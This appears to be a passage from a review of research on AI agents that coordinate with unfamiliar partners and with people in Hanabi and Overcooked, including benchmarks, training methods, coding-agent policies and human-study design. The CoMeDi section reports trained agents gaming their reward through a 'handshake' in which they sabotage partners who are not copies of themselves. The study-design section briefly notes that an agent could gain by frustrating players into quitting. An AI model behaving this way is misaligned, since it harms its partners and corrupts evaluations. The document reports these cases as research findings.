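The researchers released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and kept the proxies on their own server. Participants register their experiment in advance, and their agent gets a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies for each team size, so they can't repeatedly adjust it to suit the proxies. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

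The table gives the first two-player results, from 2025. Prediction loss is lower when an agent assigns higher probabilities to the moves people made.

| Method | Average score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, without human data | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of the public games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play, which trains with 36 self-play agents and their earlier versions | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
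| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| The proxies' two-stage method, on the public games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with a guide to the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the guide | 5.43 | 0 | Not tested |
| Behavioural cloning on the public games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *For comparison: the proxies with their own copies* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |
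| *For comparison: best response to a clone of the full dataset* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |

Off-belief learning, which trains agents to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions, came within two points of the proxies' own score without using any human games. Human data is still useful, but the methods couldn't extract enough from the small public set. When the clone learned from the full dataset instead, the best response to it rose from 19.41 to 22.59, which is higher than off-belief learning's score. The 22.59 may be inflated, however, because the agent's training partner learned from the same games as the proxies that tested it.

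The clone of the public games was the best of the tested entries at predicting people's moves, with a loss of 0.86, but it was the worst teammate on the list. It scored only 2.12 because a player that is right about half the time can still lose three lives quickly. The best response to that clone predicted human moves very poorly but scored 19.41. An agent can evidently play well with human-like partners without playing like them, so measuring how well it imitates people can't replace testing it as a teammate.

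Other-play's median score of 19 is five points above its average because it often did well but scored zero in many other games. A median of 0 means that at least half the games ended with no points.

Some of the rankings are less certain than 1,000 games would suggest. The self-play and fictitious co-play entries each come from one training run, and another seed might have scored higher or lower. DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, played only 100 games. It came first with three players and the guide, scoring 14.62, but the next-best method scored 14.03 and off-belief learning wasn't included.

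### Which people the proxies represent

All the human games follow the H-Group conventions, a documented set of strategies popular on hanab.live. The challenge's researchers reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy, and that players mix and adapt them according to their skill. But people who have never learned the conventions may play quite differently, and an agent that suits the proxies perfectly could still confuse these players.

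The partners are also not very varied by the standard of the 2019 protocol. The two proxies for each team size play well with each other, which the researchers take as a sign that they learned compatible strategies. This is reassuring about the training method, but it means a two-player agent is tested with something close to one partner.

The players in the data are also unusually successful. The released games average 23.37 points with two players and 23.25 with three, and none scores below 13. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares the two-player games with another collection from the same website and the same community of players, which averages 18.52. The released set includes no games in which the team lost all its lives. The full two-player dataset, which averages 23.09, seems to leave out such games as well, since its lowest score is 1.

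This selection removes much of the data that a test of teamwork needs. Misunderstandings are easiest to find in games that end in disaster, and a clone that never sees those games can't learn how people behave as a partnership fails. The reinforcement-learning stage makes the proxies more robust, but they train only with copies of themselves, so they don't learn how people recover from an odd hint given by an unfamiliar partner.

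The proxies take a partner's earlier moves into account, and the researchers argue that this lets the proxies respond when a partner uses another convention. But the proxies don't learn from one game to the next, whereas a person who had lost two games to the same misunderstanding would probably try something else in the third.

The challenge's researchers had not tested the proxies with people when they published the benchmark. They call such a test the ultimate validation and propose comparing people's performance and experience when they play with a proxy and when they play with another person. It would also be worth having people play with the agents on the leaderboard to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

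## Training an agent for partners it has not met

In ordinary self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself and earns points for any habit they share, including habits that a stranger has no reason to expect. Some researchers change the training so that such habits no longer earn points, while others train the agent with many different partners. In 2026, language models that write an agent's policy as a program outperformed the earlier methods on the OvercookedV2 and Yokai benchmarks.

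### Other-play: relabelling the game

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-round game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent chooses 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent chooses 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A self-play pair learns to always choose action 1 or always choose action 2, and earns 2 points either way. The rules favour neither action, so agents from different pairs will match half the time and average 0 points. They would do better to choose action 3, which earns 1 point with any partner.

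If actions 1 and 2 swap names, the payoff table stays the same. This swap is a symmetry of the game, meaning a renaming of states, actions or observations that doesn't change the rules, the rewards or the chances of each opening state. In Hanabi, the five colours can swap names in any way, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries.

Other-play uses these symmetries as follows:

1. The researchers list the game's symmetries before training.
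2. At the start of each practice game, the training program picks one at random and applies it to one player's observations and moves.
3. The pair plays the game and learns from the score as usual.

For two players, the training objective is

J_OP(π) = the average over all symmetries φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the renaming. A pair that always chooses action 1 now earns 2 points in half its games and loses 2 in the other half, when the renaming turns the partner's action 1 into action 2. Its average is 0. A pair that always chooses action 3 still earns 1, so the agents learn action 3.

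In Hanabi, this makes it useless to give red a special meaning, because the partner may see red as blue. A rule such as "a hint of any colour means your newest card is playable" still works. But so does a rule that uses numbers for the same purpose, and a partner who learned one rule would misread hints that follow the other.

Other-play suits games with obvious symmetries, such as the interchangeable colours in Hanabi and Yokai. Researchers must know the symmetries to use it properly, which Forkel's team considers the method's main drawback.

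### Off-belief learning: ignoring the partner's habits

Private codes arise in self-play because an agent learns what its partner's moves usually mean. Off-belief learning prevents these codes by having the agent interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. The first reference policy normally picks moves at random. For future moves, the agent assumes that both players will use the policy it is learning.

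The Cat-Dog game shows how this works. Suppose Bob sees the light go on. A random Alice would choose each of her four options a quarter of the time, whichever pet she saw, so Bob calculates

P(cat | light on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½.

The light gives Bob no information about the pet, so a guess is worth 0 points on average and he bails out for 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 points if she uses the light and 1 if she bails out. She removes the wall instead, because Bob will then see the pet and guess correctly, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5 points.

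Training with a random Bob, by contrast, taught Alice to bail out. In off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's past moves as random but still acts sensibly on what he sees.

Researchers can then repeat the training at a higher level, using the finished policy as the new reference. A level-one Hanabi player chooses hints for the facts they contain. A level-two player can also learn from the choice of hint, for example that a card is probably playable because a level-one partner chose to mention it. Every run starts from the same reference, so separate runs tend to reach similar conventions.

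The method suits games like Hanabi, where one player's moves reveal hidden facts to another. It needs a simulator that can generate the imagined past positions, and every extra level requires more training. The extra levels don't always help. In the nine-card Yokai game, Chirra and colleagues report inter-seed cross-play scores of 2.3 at level one, a high of 2.8 at level four, and 2.5 at level five.

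Hayler and colleagues also point out that an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random will disregard a convention the two have just worked out together. Such an agent is therefore unsuitable for kitchens like those in OvercookedV2's Test-Time Protocol Formation, where cooks have to agree on a signal as they play.

### Strong entropy regularisation: keeping choices random

Many learning programs already give agents a small bonus for unpredictable choices, to stop them settling on one habit too early. The size of the bonus depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

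entropy = −(the sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln π(a)).

An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0. One that picks evenly among three actions has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1. In a one-round game, training maximises

average score + α × (the two players' total entropy),

where α sets the weight of the bonus.

Forkel's team proved that if α is large enough, training leads to the same pair of policies from any starting point, and that these policies treat symmetric options alike. Agents from separate runs then play together as well as agents from the same run.

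In the payoff table above, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At α = 1.2, each player ends up choosing action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. Actions 1 and 2 cancel out on average, so the pair earns a point only when at least one player chooses action 3. Its average is

1 − 0.56² = 0.69.

The researchers then remove the randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action. Both agents now choose action 3 and earn the full point. The method reaches the same answer as other-play but does not need a list of symmetries.

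The proof assumes perfectly smooth learning and a separate adjustable number for each action after each possible history, which is unrealistic for a neural network. It also covers only a bonus for randomness in the current move. If training also rewards a move for the randomness it makes possible later, two incompatible solutions can remain however large α is.

The evidence for larger games therefore comes from experiments. In Hanabi, α = 0.05 was enough for the near-perfect cross-play described in earlier sections. In Overcooked, cross-play could still improve as α rose to 0.50, above the range of 0.005 to 0.1 used in the earlier studies that Forkel's team knew of.

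Too much randomness in training can teach an agent the wrong policy. If Bob guesses almost arbitrarily in the Cat-Dog game, Alice does best to bail out for 1 point. Making her choice consistent afterwards won't earn her the 5 points she could get by removing the wall. Forkel and colleagues give a toy game where their method provably misses the best policy that respects the game's symmetries. In Yokai, agents random enough to agree with each other could hardly play.

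### Fictitious co-play: training with a population

Instead of discouraging conventions, researchers can expose an agent to many of them. Fictitious co-play does this in two stages:

1. Train several pairs by self-play, each from a different seed.
2. Put one partner from each pair into a pool, along with two earlier versions of it.
3. Train a new agent with partners picked at random from the pool.

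The first two steps build the pool and the last produces the agent that people will meet. It learns to maximise

the average over partners π_H in the pool of J(π_A, π_H).

Partners trained from different random seeds learn different conventions, and earlier versions of these partners stand in for less skilled ones. The agent also needs to remember what has happened in the game to work out what kind of partner it has.

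This approach needs neither human data nor known symmetries, and it suits games like the original Overcooked, where an agent can see what its partner is doing and adjust. However, it is hard to build a pool of training partners that resemble those the agent will meet.

### Partners who like tomatoes

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that every partner in these pools tries to score as many points as possible, while a person may have other preferences.

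In one Overcooked kitchen, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned to make onion soup. The final agent then kept adding onions when its partner was trying to make tomato soup, and the mixed soups were worthless.

Yu's team gives each training partner a hidden reward of its own:

hidden reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m.

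Each φ records a game event, such as picking up a tomato, and each w says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train a partner to pursue its hidden reward alongside an agent that pursues the game's points.
3. Discard partners that cause much the same events as others in the pool.
4. Train the final agent with the remaining partners, for the game's points alone.

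Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a sensible choice under some hidden reward. The proof guarantees very little, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally sensible. The method's practical value depends on whether random reward weights produce partners who resemble people.

The human study suggests that they help. The agent scored higher with real people than the comparison methods did, and participants rated it the most assistive. It also did better with hand-written partners that differed clearly from those in its pool. The method suits games where designers can list the events people are likely to care about.

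### CoMeDi: partners with incompatible conventions

Different seeds may also produce partners that differ only in trivial ways, such as the route they take to the onions. Sarkar and colleagues therefore count a new convention as different only if it scores badly when paired with the existing ones. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another and rewards each for working well with a copy of itself and badly with the most compatible earlier convention.

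Rewarding an agent for scoring well with its own copy and poorly with other agents gives it an incentive to cheat. In Overcooked, a cook can put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. If its partner picks up the plate, the cook treats the partner as its own copy and cooperates. Otherwise it sabotages the game. Sarkar's team calls this a handshake. It makes two conventions look incompatible, though they may share the same strategy.

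To prevent handshakes, the team adds practice games that begin with a mixture of moves from self-play and from play with the earlier convention. At a random moment, the game switches to ordinary self-play without warning, and only the points after the switch count. A cook that has started to sabotage its partner will lose points of its own. The full loss for convention n, which training minimises, is

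L = −J(π_n, π_n) + α J(π_n, π*) − β J_M(π_n, π*),

where π* is the most compatible earlier convention and J_M is the score in the mixed games.

The weight β has to be neither too small nor too large. In a test game, two players move along a line of five positions and earn points for landing in the same place. With β = 0, in 16% of games with the earlier convention, a player deliberately stepped off the line, which ended the game with a large penalty. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the new convention earned the full 2 points when paired with a copy of itself. With β = 1, the new convention repeated the earlier one in 24% of games.

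Sarkar's team then trained one agent through self-play and by imitating eight Overcooked conventions. They tested it with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout. The table gives average scores.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| The same method without mixed games | 2.48 |
| A method that rewards any difference in actions | 2.24 |
| Ordinary self-play | 2.08 |
| An expert human player | 3.25 |

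CoMeDi's lead is clear over the other agents (p < 0.001) but less clear over the expert (p = 0.045). Participants also rated CoMeDi highest on every survey question. They complained that the self-play agent and the agent trained for differences in actions often blocked them or stood idle.

For 20 of the 25 participants, the most common convention was the one that ordinary self-play had learned. The self-play agent still scored worst, so learning the most popular convention wasn't enough to play well with people. CoMeDi probably did better largely because it could cope when people departed from that convention.

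### Partners who take detours

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by making parts of the game unattractive to the training partner. The training program picks a state from earlier games and deducts points from the partner for getting close to it:

partner's reward = game reward − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A cook with a penalty on one side of the kitchen learns to go round the other way. The main agent plays the game without penalties, sometimes with its own copy and sometimes with a partner that takes such detours, and doesn't know which state is blocked. As training continues, the program blocks essential states less often, such as the place where cooks collect plates.

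The table gives average scores between separately trained agents in the original Overcooked.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

The self-play baseline in Kang's comparison is surprisingly weak. In Gessler's experiments, ordinary self-play agents averaged 257 in Cramped Room and 138 in Forced Coordination. Kang's team also tuned its method for each environment, so the size of the method's lead may not carry over to other set-ups.

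Forty people then played 60-second games with the agents without knowing which method had produced each one. State blocking had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated its teamwork the smoothest. The collision count is useful because a fast agent could score well while getting in its partner's way.

### When one agent can't suit everyone

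A larger pool of training partners can make the final agent less adaptable. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number correctly, loses one for guessing wrong, and gets 0 if he passes. He then learns the right answer.

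If each number has its own signal, there are 4! = 24 possible codes. A Bob who remembers the answers will know the whole code after seeing three different signals, so adapting to Alice is well worthwhile. But as the pool of training Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them tended to settle on one fixed way of playing that did not suit any of them especially well.

Ni's team instead sorts the partners into groups and trains a specialist for each. It measures how similar two pairs are by dividing their cross-play score by their self-play score:

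s(A, B) = [J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A)] / [J(π¹_A, π²_A) + J(π¹_B, π²_B)].

During a game, another network infers what the partner is trying to do, and the agent switches to the specialist for the most similar group. Switching specialists did about as well as a single Bob when the pool was small and better when it was large. The team reports the same pattern in Overcooked. A partner who fits none of the groups remains a problem, because the agent can choose only among the specialists it has.

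### Coding agents: writing the policy as a program

Chirra and colleagues took a different approach from all of these methods. Their coding agents are language models with standard programming tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each run works as follows:

1. The model receives the rules of the game, a template for the policy and a program for running test games. It can't use the internet or see the game's source code.
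2. Its instructions are to write a policy that will play well with independently written partners. They warn against private conventions that work only with a copy.
3. The model writes a policy, tests it by self-play and revises it for up to two hours. It records the reason for each change and the result.
4. It chooses the version that it expects to do best with strangers, which may not be the one with the highest self-play score.
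5. The finished program plays without any further calls to the model.

A run has no access to the policies from other runs, so cross-play can't be measured during the run. The researchers also worded the instructions differently for each run, in case identical instructions led to identical conventions.

The table gives average scores in OvercookedV2 for inter-seed cross-play, in which policies trained from different random seeds play together. Six policies were trained with each model and paired with each other. "Mixed starts" is Gessler's method of starting practice games from situations that other pairs had created.

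| Kitchen | Self-play | Mixed starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
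| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The Test-Time results are the most striking because a fixed convention isn't enough there. Programs written by different models also worked well together, scoring higher in every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting than the best earlier method did in inter-seed cross-play.

In nine-card Yokai with the memory aid, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 7.0 in inter-seed cross-play, close to GPT-6 Astra's 7.3 and well above other-play's 4.8. Weaker models did much worse; GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 0.7 in the same game, and 4 in Test-Time Wide.

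The instructions also affect how well a model works with new partners. When the researchers told the models only to maximise their self-play score in OvercookedV2, the stronger models scored higher with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped more with policies from other runs. A stronger model can evidently also invent more effective conventions that only its copies know, so its skill helps unfamiliar partners only if it aims to work with them.

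### Did the models already know the games?

A language model's training data may have included descriptions of OvercookedV2, whereas the earlier methods start with no knowledge of the game. Chirra's team therefore asked four models to name the six kitchens, describe their difficulties and draw their layouts.

GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or explain what made any of them difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, though none of the models drew a kitchen exactly right. Fable beat Astra in only three of the six kitchens in the table above. If remembered solutions explained the scores, Fable should have had a clearer advantage.

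The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling Hanabi's H-Group conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions.

The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In Block Grid, self-play agents scored 90 with their copies but 31 in cross-play, where they were paired with policies from other runs. Astra's policies scored lower with their copies, at 74, but much higher in cross-play, at 66. In Pipeline Cook, self-play agents scored 80 with their copies and 36 in cross-play, while Astra's policies scored 81 and 77.

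These checks make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised solutions, but they can't rule out a more general advantage. Two runs of the same model share a great deal of background knowledge, so the same signal may come naturally to both. Chirra and colleagues point out that people share background knowledge too. However, the signals that come naturally to a person may differ from those that come naturally to a model.

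### In Hanabi, the partner changes the ranking

For Hanabi, Chirra's team tested with the AH2AC2 proxies, the Will-Hanabi bot and partners from other runs. The bot is a program from the Hanabi community, and the team set it to follow the H-Group's Level 1 conventions. Only some of the coding agents received a written guide to those conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With the AH2AC2 proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
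|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Strong entropy regularisation | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
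| Hybrid of Astra's policy and self-play | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid of Fable's policy and self-play | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Strong entropy regularisation ranks first in inter-seed cross-play but last with the proxies. Its agents agree almost perfectly with each other on conventions that human-like partners don't share. A researcher who looked only at the first two columns would see it well ahead of Fable's policies and choose it, but it is a far worse partner for either bot.

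The two off-belief agents differ in their level and learning algorithm. The level-6 agent is slightly better in inter-seed cross-play but almost five points worse with the proxies, so knowing that an agent was trained with off-belief learning isn't enough to predict how well it will play with a new partner.

The guide raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than five points but didn't clearly help with the proxies. Both partners are linked to the H-Group conventions, but the bot follows the beginner's rules consistently, while the proxies learned from people who mix many techniques. Playing with a partner that follows written rules is therefore a separate test from playing with one that has actual human habits.

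### Two scores for off-belief learning

Off-belief learning scored 21.04 with the proxies on the 2025 leaderboard but 19.70 in this table. Chirra and colleagues don't explain the difference. They averaged the scores of four trained agents, each of which played 1,024 games in each seat, and scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives. Their margin of error is 0.16, so chance in the deals probably doesn't explain the gap.

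When paired with copies of themselves, the proxies average 23.80 in Chirra's newer tests but 22.76 on the leaderboard. Off-belief learning scores lower in the newer tests, so stricter scoring alone can't explain both differences. The two studies probably ran different versions of the proxies or had them choose moves differently. Until someone finds the cause, it isn't safe to compare scores from the two tables.

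### The hybrid method

The coding agents' programs follow written conventions well but score several points lower than neural networks in ordinary Hanabi self-play. Chirra's team suspects this is because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game has revealed. Neural networks learn to do this over billions of turns of practice, but they can't read a guide to the conventions.

The hybrid method trains a neural network by self-play with strong entropy regularisation. At each turn, the coding agent's program also names the move it would make, and the network pays a penalty if it gives that move a low probability:

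L = L_SP + λ × (the average of −ln p),

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, p is the network's probability for the program's move, and λ is 0.2. If p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.02. If p is 0.1, it is 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46. The network can still overrule the program when another move is clearly better, but it has a reason to keep the program's conventions.

This resembles the training of the AH2AC2 proxies, but the hybrid needs no human games because its example is a program based on a written guide.

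The hybrids score about 21 to 22 points with both kinds of test partner, the best results in the table. They score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). The hybrid loses its lead over the coding agent's own program as teams grow. With three players, the hybrid based on Astra's program scores 22.91 with the bot, and the program itself scores 22.72. With four players the two are about level, at 22.28 and 22.40, and with five the program leads by 20.91 to 20.03.

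The models also learned the finesse from the guide, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card that nobody has mentioned. In three-player games without the guide, Astra's policies almost never tried a finesse and never completed one. With the guide, they completed 32% of the finesses that came up, and the hybrid completed 45%. The Will-Hanabi bot completes 48% when it plays with copies of itself.

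No people took part in these tests. Chirra and colleagues caution that the results aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. A person may know other conventions, forget the agreed ones or change tactics after a mistake, and none of these partners tests an agent against all of these behaviours.

### Why did earlier language models coordinate so badly?

An earlier study by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found that language models coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers used nine small games, including Cat-Dog, to test models that chose each move themselves and models that wrote a policy as code. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games when they chose each move themselves.

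The models that wrote code seemed worse still, and tended to fall back on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. In a game about matching hints to objects, models that chose their own moves did as well as people, while those that wrote code did poorly.

In both studies, the models were told they would play with independently developed partners, so the instructions don't explain why the later results were so much better. The later study used newer models, and they could test and revise their programs, whereas Hayler's had to write theirs in one attempt.

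Chirra's team separated these two changes by also having its models write policies in one attempt. These are the average inter-seed cross-play scores in Test-Time Simple:

| Model | One attempt | After testing and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 155 |

Astra's single attempts beat the best earlier learning method in nine of ten game settings, so a strong model can do well without any testing. Revision improved on the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons, though not for Luna in this kitchen. Programming tools alone didn't help much. The first policies models submitted with those tools, before seeing any test results, beat the single attempts in only eight of the 30 comparisons.

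The games also differ in that OvercookedV2 gives cooks a chance to notice and correct a misunderstanding, while in Cat-Dog one wrong assumption decides the result. Newer models aren't reliably better at Cat-Dog. Hayler's team found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even though Sol's programs did well in OvercookedV2.

Hayler and colleagues also proposed that independent developers all give their models the same short set of principles. Their hand-written version, an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, is the one that led models to remove the wall in Cat-Dog. When the models chose their own moves, it reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. An automatic search found a shorter version, an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations, which helped Grok more than the hand-written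 one did.

Chirra's results show that the best current models can write programs that coordinate well in much larger games, but they don't overturn Hayler's findings about single decisions made without feedback. Running the newest coding agents on the same nine games would show how much of the weakness Hayler found remains.

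## Running a study with human players

Unlike bots, people change over the course of a study. They learn between games, get tired and form opinions of their partner. Researchers who test an agent with people therefore have to make most of their design decisions before anyone plays.

### Whom to recruit

Beginners and experts may judge the same agent very differently. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that experienced players rated one learned agent much lower than beginners did. Researchers should decide which players they want to draw conclusions about, and record each player's experience. They usually have to rely on players' own ratings of their skill, because a Hanabi score depends on both partners.

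Many researchers recruit whoever is nearby. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 for the Overcooked study in *Who is Helping Whom?*, and 23 of them didn't know the game. Such a group can show how an agent does with newcomers, but the results may not hold for regular players, who have habits that newcomers lack.

Tying pay to score can give players a reason to care about the result. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) paid each Hanabi player $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score.

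### Practice games and the order of partners

Players in the 2021 Hanabi study had one practice game, but their scores still rose significantly between their first three games and their last three (p = 0.009). If everyone had played with the same agent first, the second agent would have looked better because its partners had had more practice. The researchers therefore counterbalanced the order, varying which agent came first. In 2025 they also quizzed players on the rules beforehand and excluded the first of the four games with each agent from the analysis.

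Luck also affects scores, because some Hanabi deals are much easier than others. Hu's team used only two deals when it tested other-play with people, so its results cover very little of the game. Siu's team let the deals vary freely, which avoids this problem but adds noise. Researchers could instead prepare many deals and use the same ones for every agent, as long as nobody plays a deal twice.

### What players know about their partner

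People may play differently when they know their partner is a program, as Carroll's team suspected in its Overcooked study. In the 2021 Hanabi study, players knew both partners were AI agents but not which was which.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) compared human and artificial partners in Hanabi. Players learned which kind of partner they had only after the games, but before the questionnaire. The information therefore couldn't affect how they played, but it could still affect their ratings. Someone with a low opinion of AI might mark a partner down after learning that it was a program. A study could measure this effect by telling half the players before they rate their partner and the other half afterwards.

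Human players can become familiar with an agent over repeated games, even if it is anonymous. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a Hanabi contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. The agents had names such as "Agent A" and kept no memory between games, but the players remembered the first game with each agent and could adjust to it in the second.

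### What to fix in advance

Researchers should write down their main measure, analysis plan and rules for excluding games before the first game. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever ones give the clearest result. In Carroll's study, the decision to exclude 41 games determined whether one of the main comparisons was significant.

Researchers also need a rule for handling unfinished games, because Bard and colleagues saw online players quit imperfect games. If abandoned games are dropped from the results, an agent could benefit from frustrating people into quitting its worst games.

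Researchers also have to choose how to score a game in which the team loses all its lives. Both of Siu's studies count the cards on the stacks, whereas the AH2AC2 tests score the game as zero, so the scores aren't comparable.

A study with more measures is more likely to have one that looks significant by chance. In 2025, Siu's team ran 18 tests on its main rating and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 18, so only p-values below 0.0028 counted as significant.

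The studies in this section rely on four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score | What the team achieved | One skilful player can make up for poor teamwork |
| Preference | Which partner a person would rather play with | It depends on which partners the person has met |
| Trust | Whether a person expects the partner to help when the outcome is uncertain | People may trust a bad partner or distrust a good one |
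| Interdependence | How often one player's action makes the other's possible | Two people who sensibly work apart get a low figure |

### How many games are enough?

Suppose researchers want to compare the average scores of two agents, and each person plays one game with one agent. The number of games needed for each agent is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference² ≈ 16 × SD² / difference².

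SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and "difference" is the smallest gap between the agents that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from a target of 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real.

With invented figures of 3 points for the standard deviation and 1 point for the difference, this gives

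16 × 9 / 1 = 144 games per agent,

or 288 people in all. To detect a gap of half a point, the researchers would need four times as many.

It is tempting to recruit 24 people per agent and have each play six games, which also makes 144. But a strong player's sixth game mostly confirms what the first five showed about that player. If each person plays m games, and a share ρ of the variance in scores comes from differences between people, the games are worth only

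total games / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented ρ of 0.5, the 144 games are worth 144 / 3.5, or about 41. The researchers would need 84 people per agent, playing 504 games, to match 144 independent games.

A more economical design has everyone play with both agents, so that each person's general skill cancels out. In the same example, half of the variance of 9 comes from differences between people, which leaves 4.5 for luck in each game. If everyone plays three games with each agent, luck gives the difference between a person's two averages a variance of 4.5/3 + 4.5/3 = 3. The number of people needed is then

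(1.96 + 0.84)² × 3 / 1² ≈ 24.

But this assumes that the better agent's advantage is the same for everybody. If it varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3, the variance rises by 9 and the study needs 7.84 × 12, or about 94 people. Having each person play more games would reduce only the variance that comes from luck, so even with unlimited games the study would need about 71 people.

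### SmartBot and other-play with 29 people

In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, the hand-written Hanabi program, with an agent trained by other-play. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent. After every game, the players rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

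Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent. Some players found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it, so a low workload rating isn't always a good sign.

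Some people strongly preferred the partner they had scored lower with. Three players reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The likely reason is that the other-play agent was hard to understand. Some agents trained by this method use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which few people would guess. One participant complained that the agent threw away cards after getting hints about them. Siu's team suggests that experts suffer most from this because they rely on recognising familiar situations. The 19 most experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than the other ten did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

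The study doesn't show that the two agents score equally well. People varied widely in which agent they scored better with. The largest gap between one person's two totals was 57 points in favour of SmartBot, or 19 points a game, while four other people scored at least 28 points more with the other-play agent. With so much variation, a study of 29 people could easily miss a gap of a point or two. It also tested only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people prefer hand-written agents in general.

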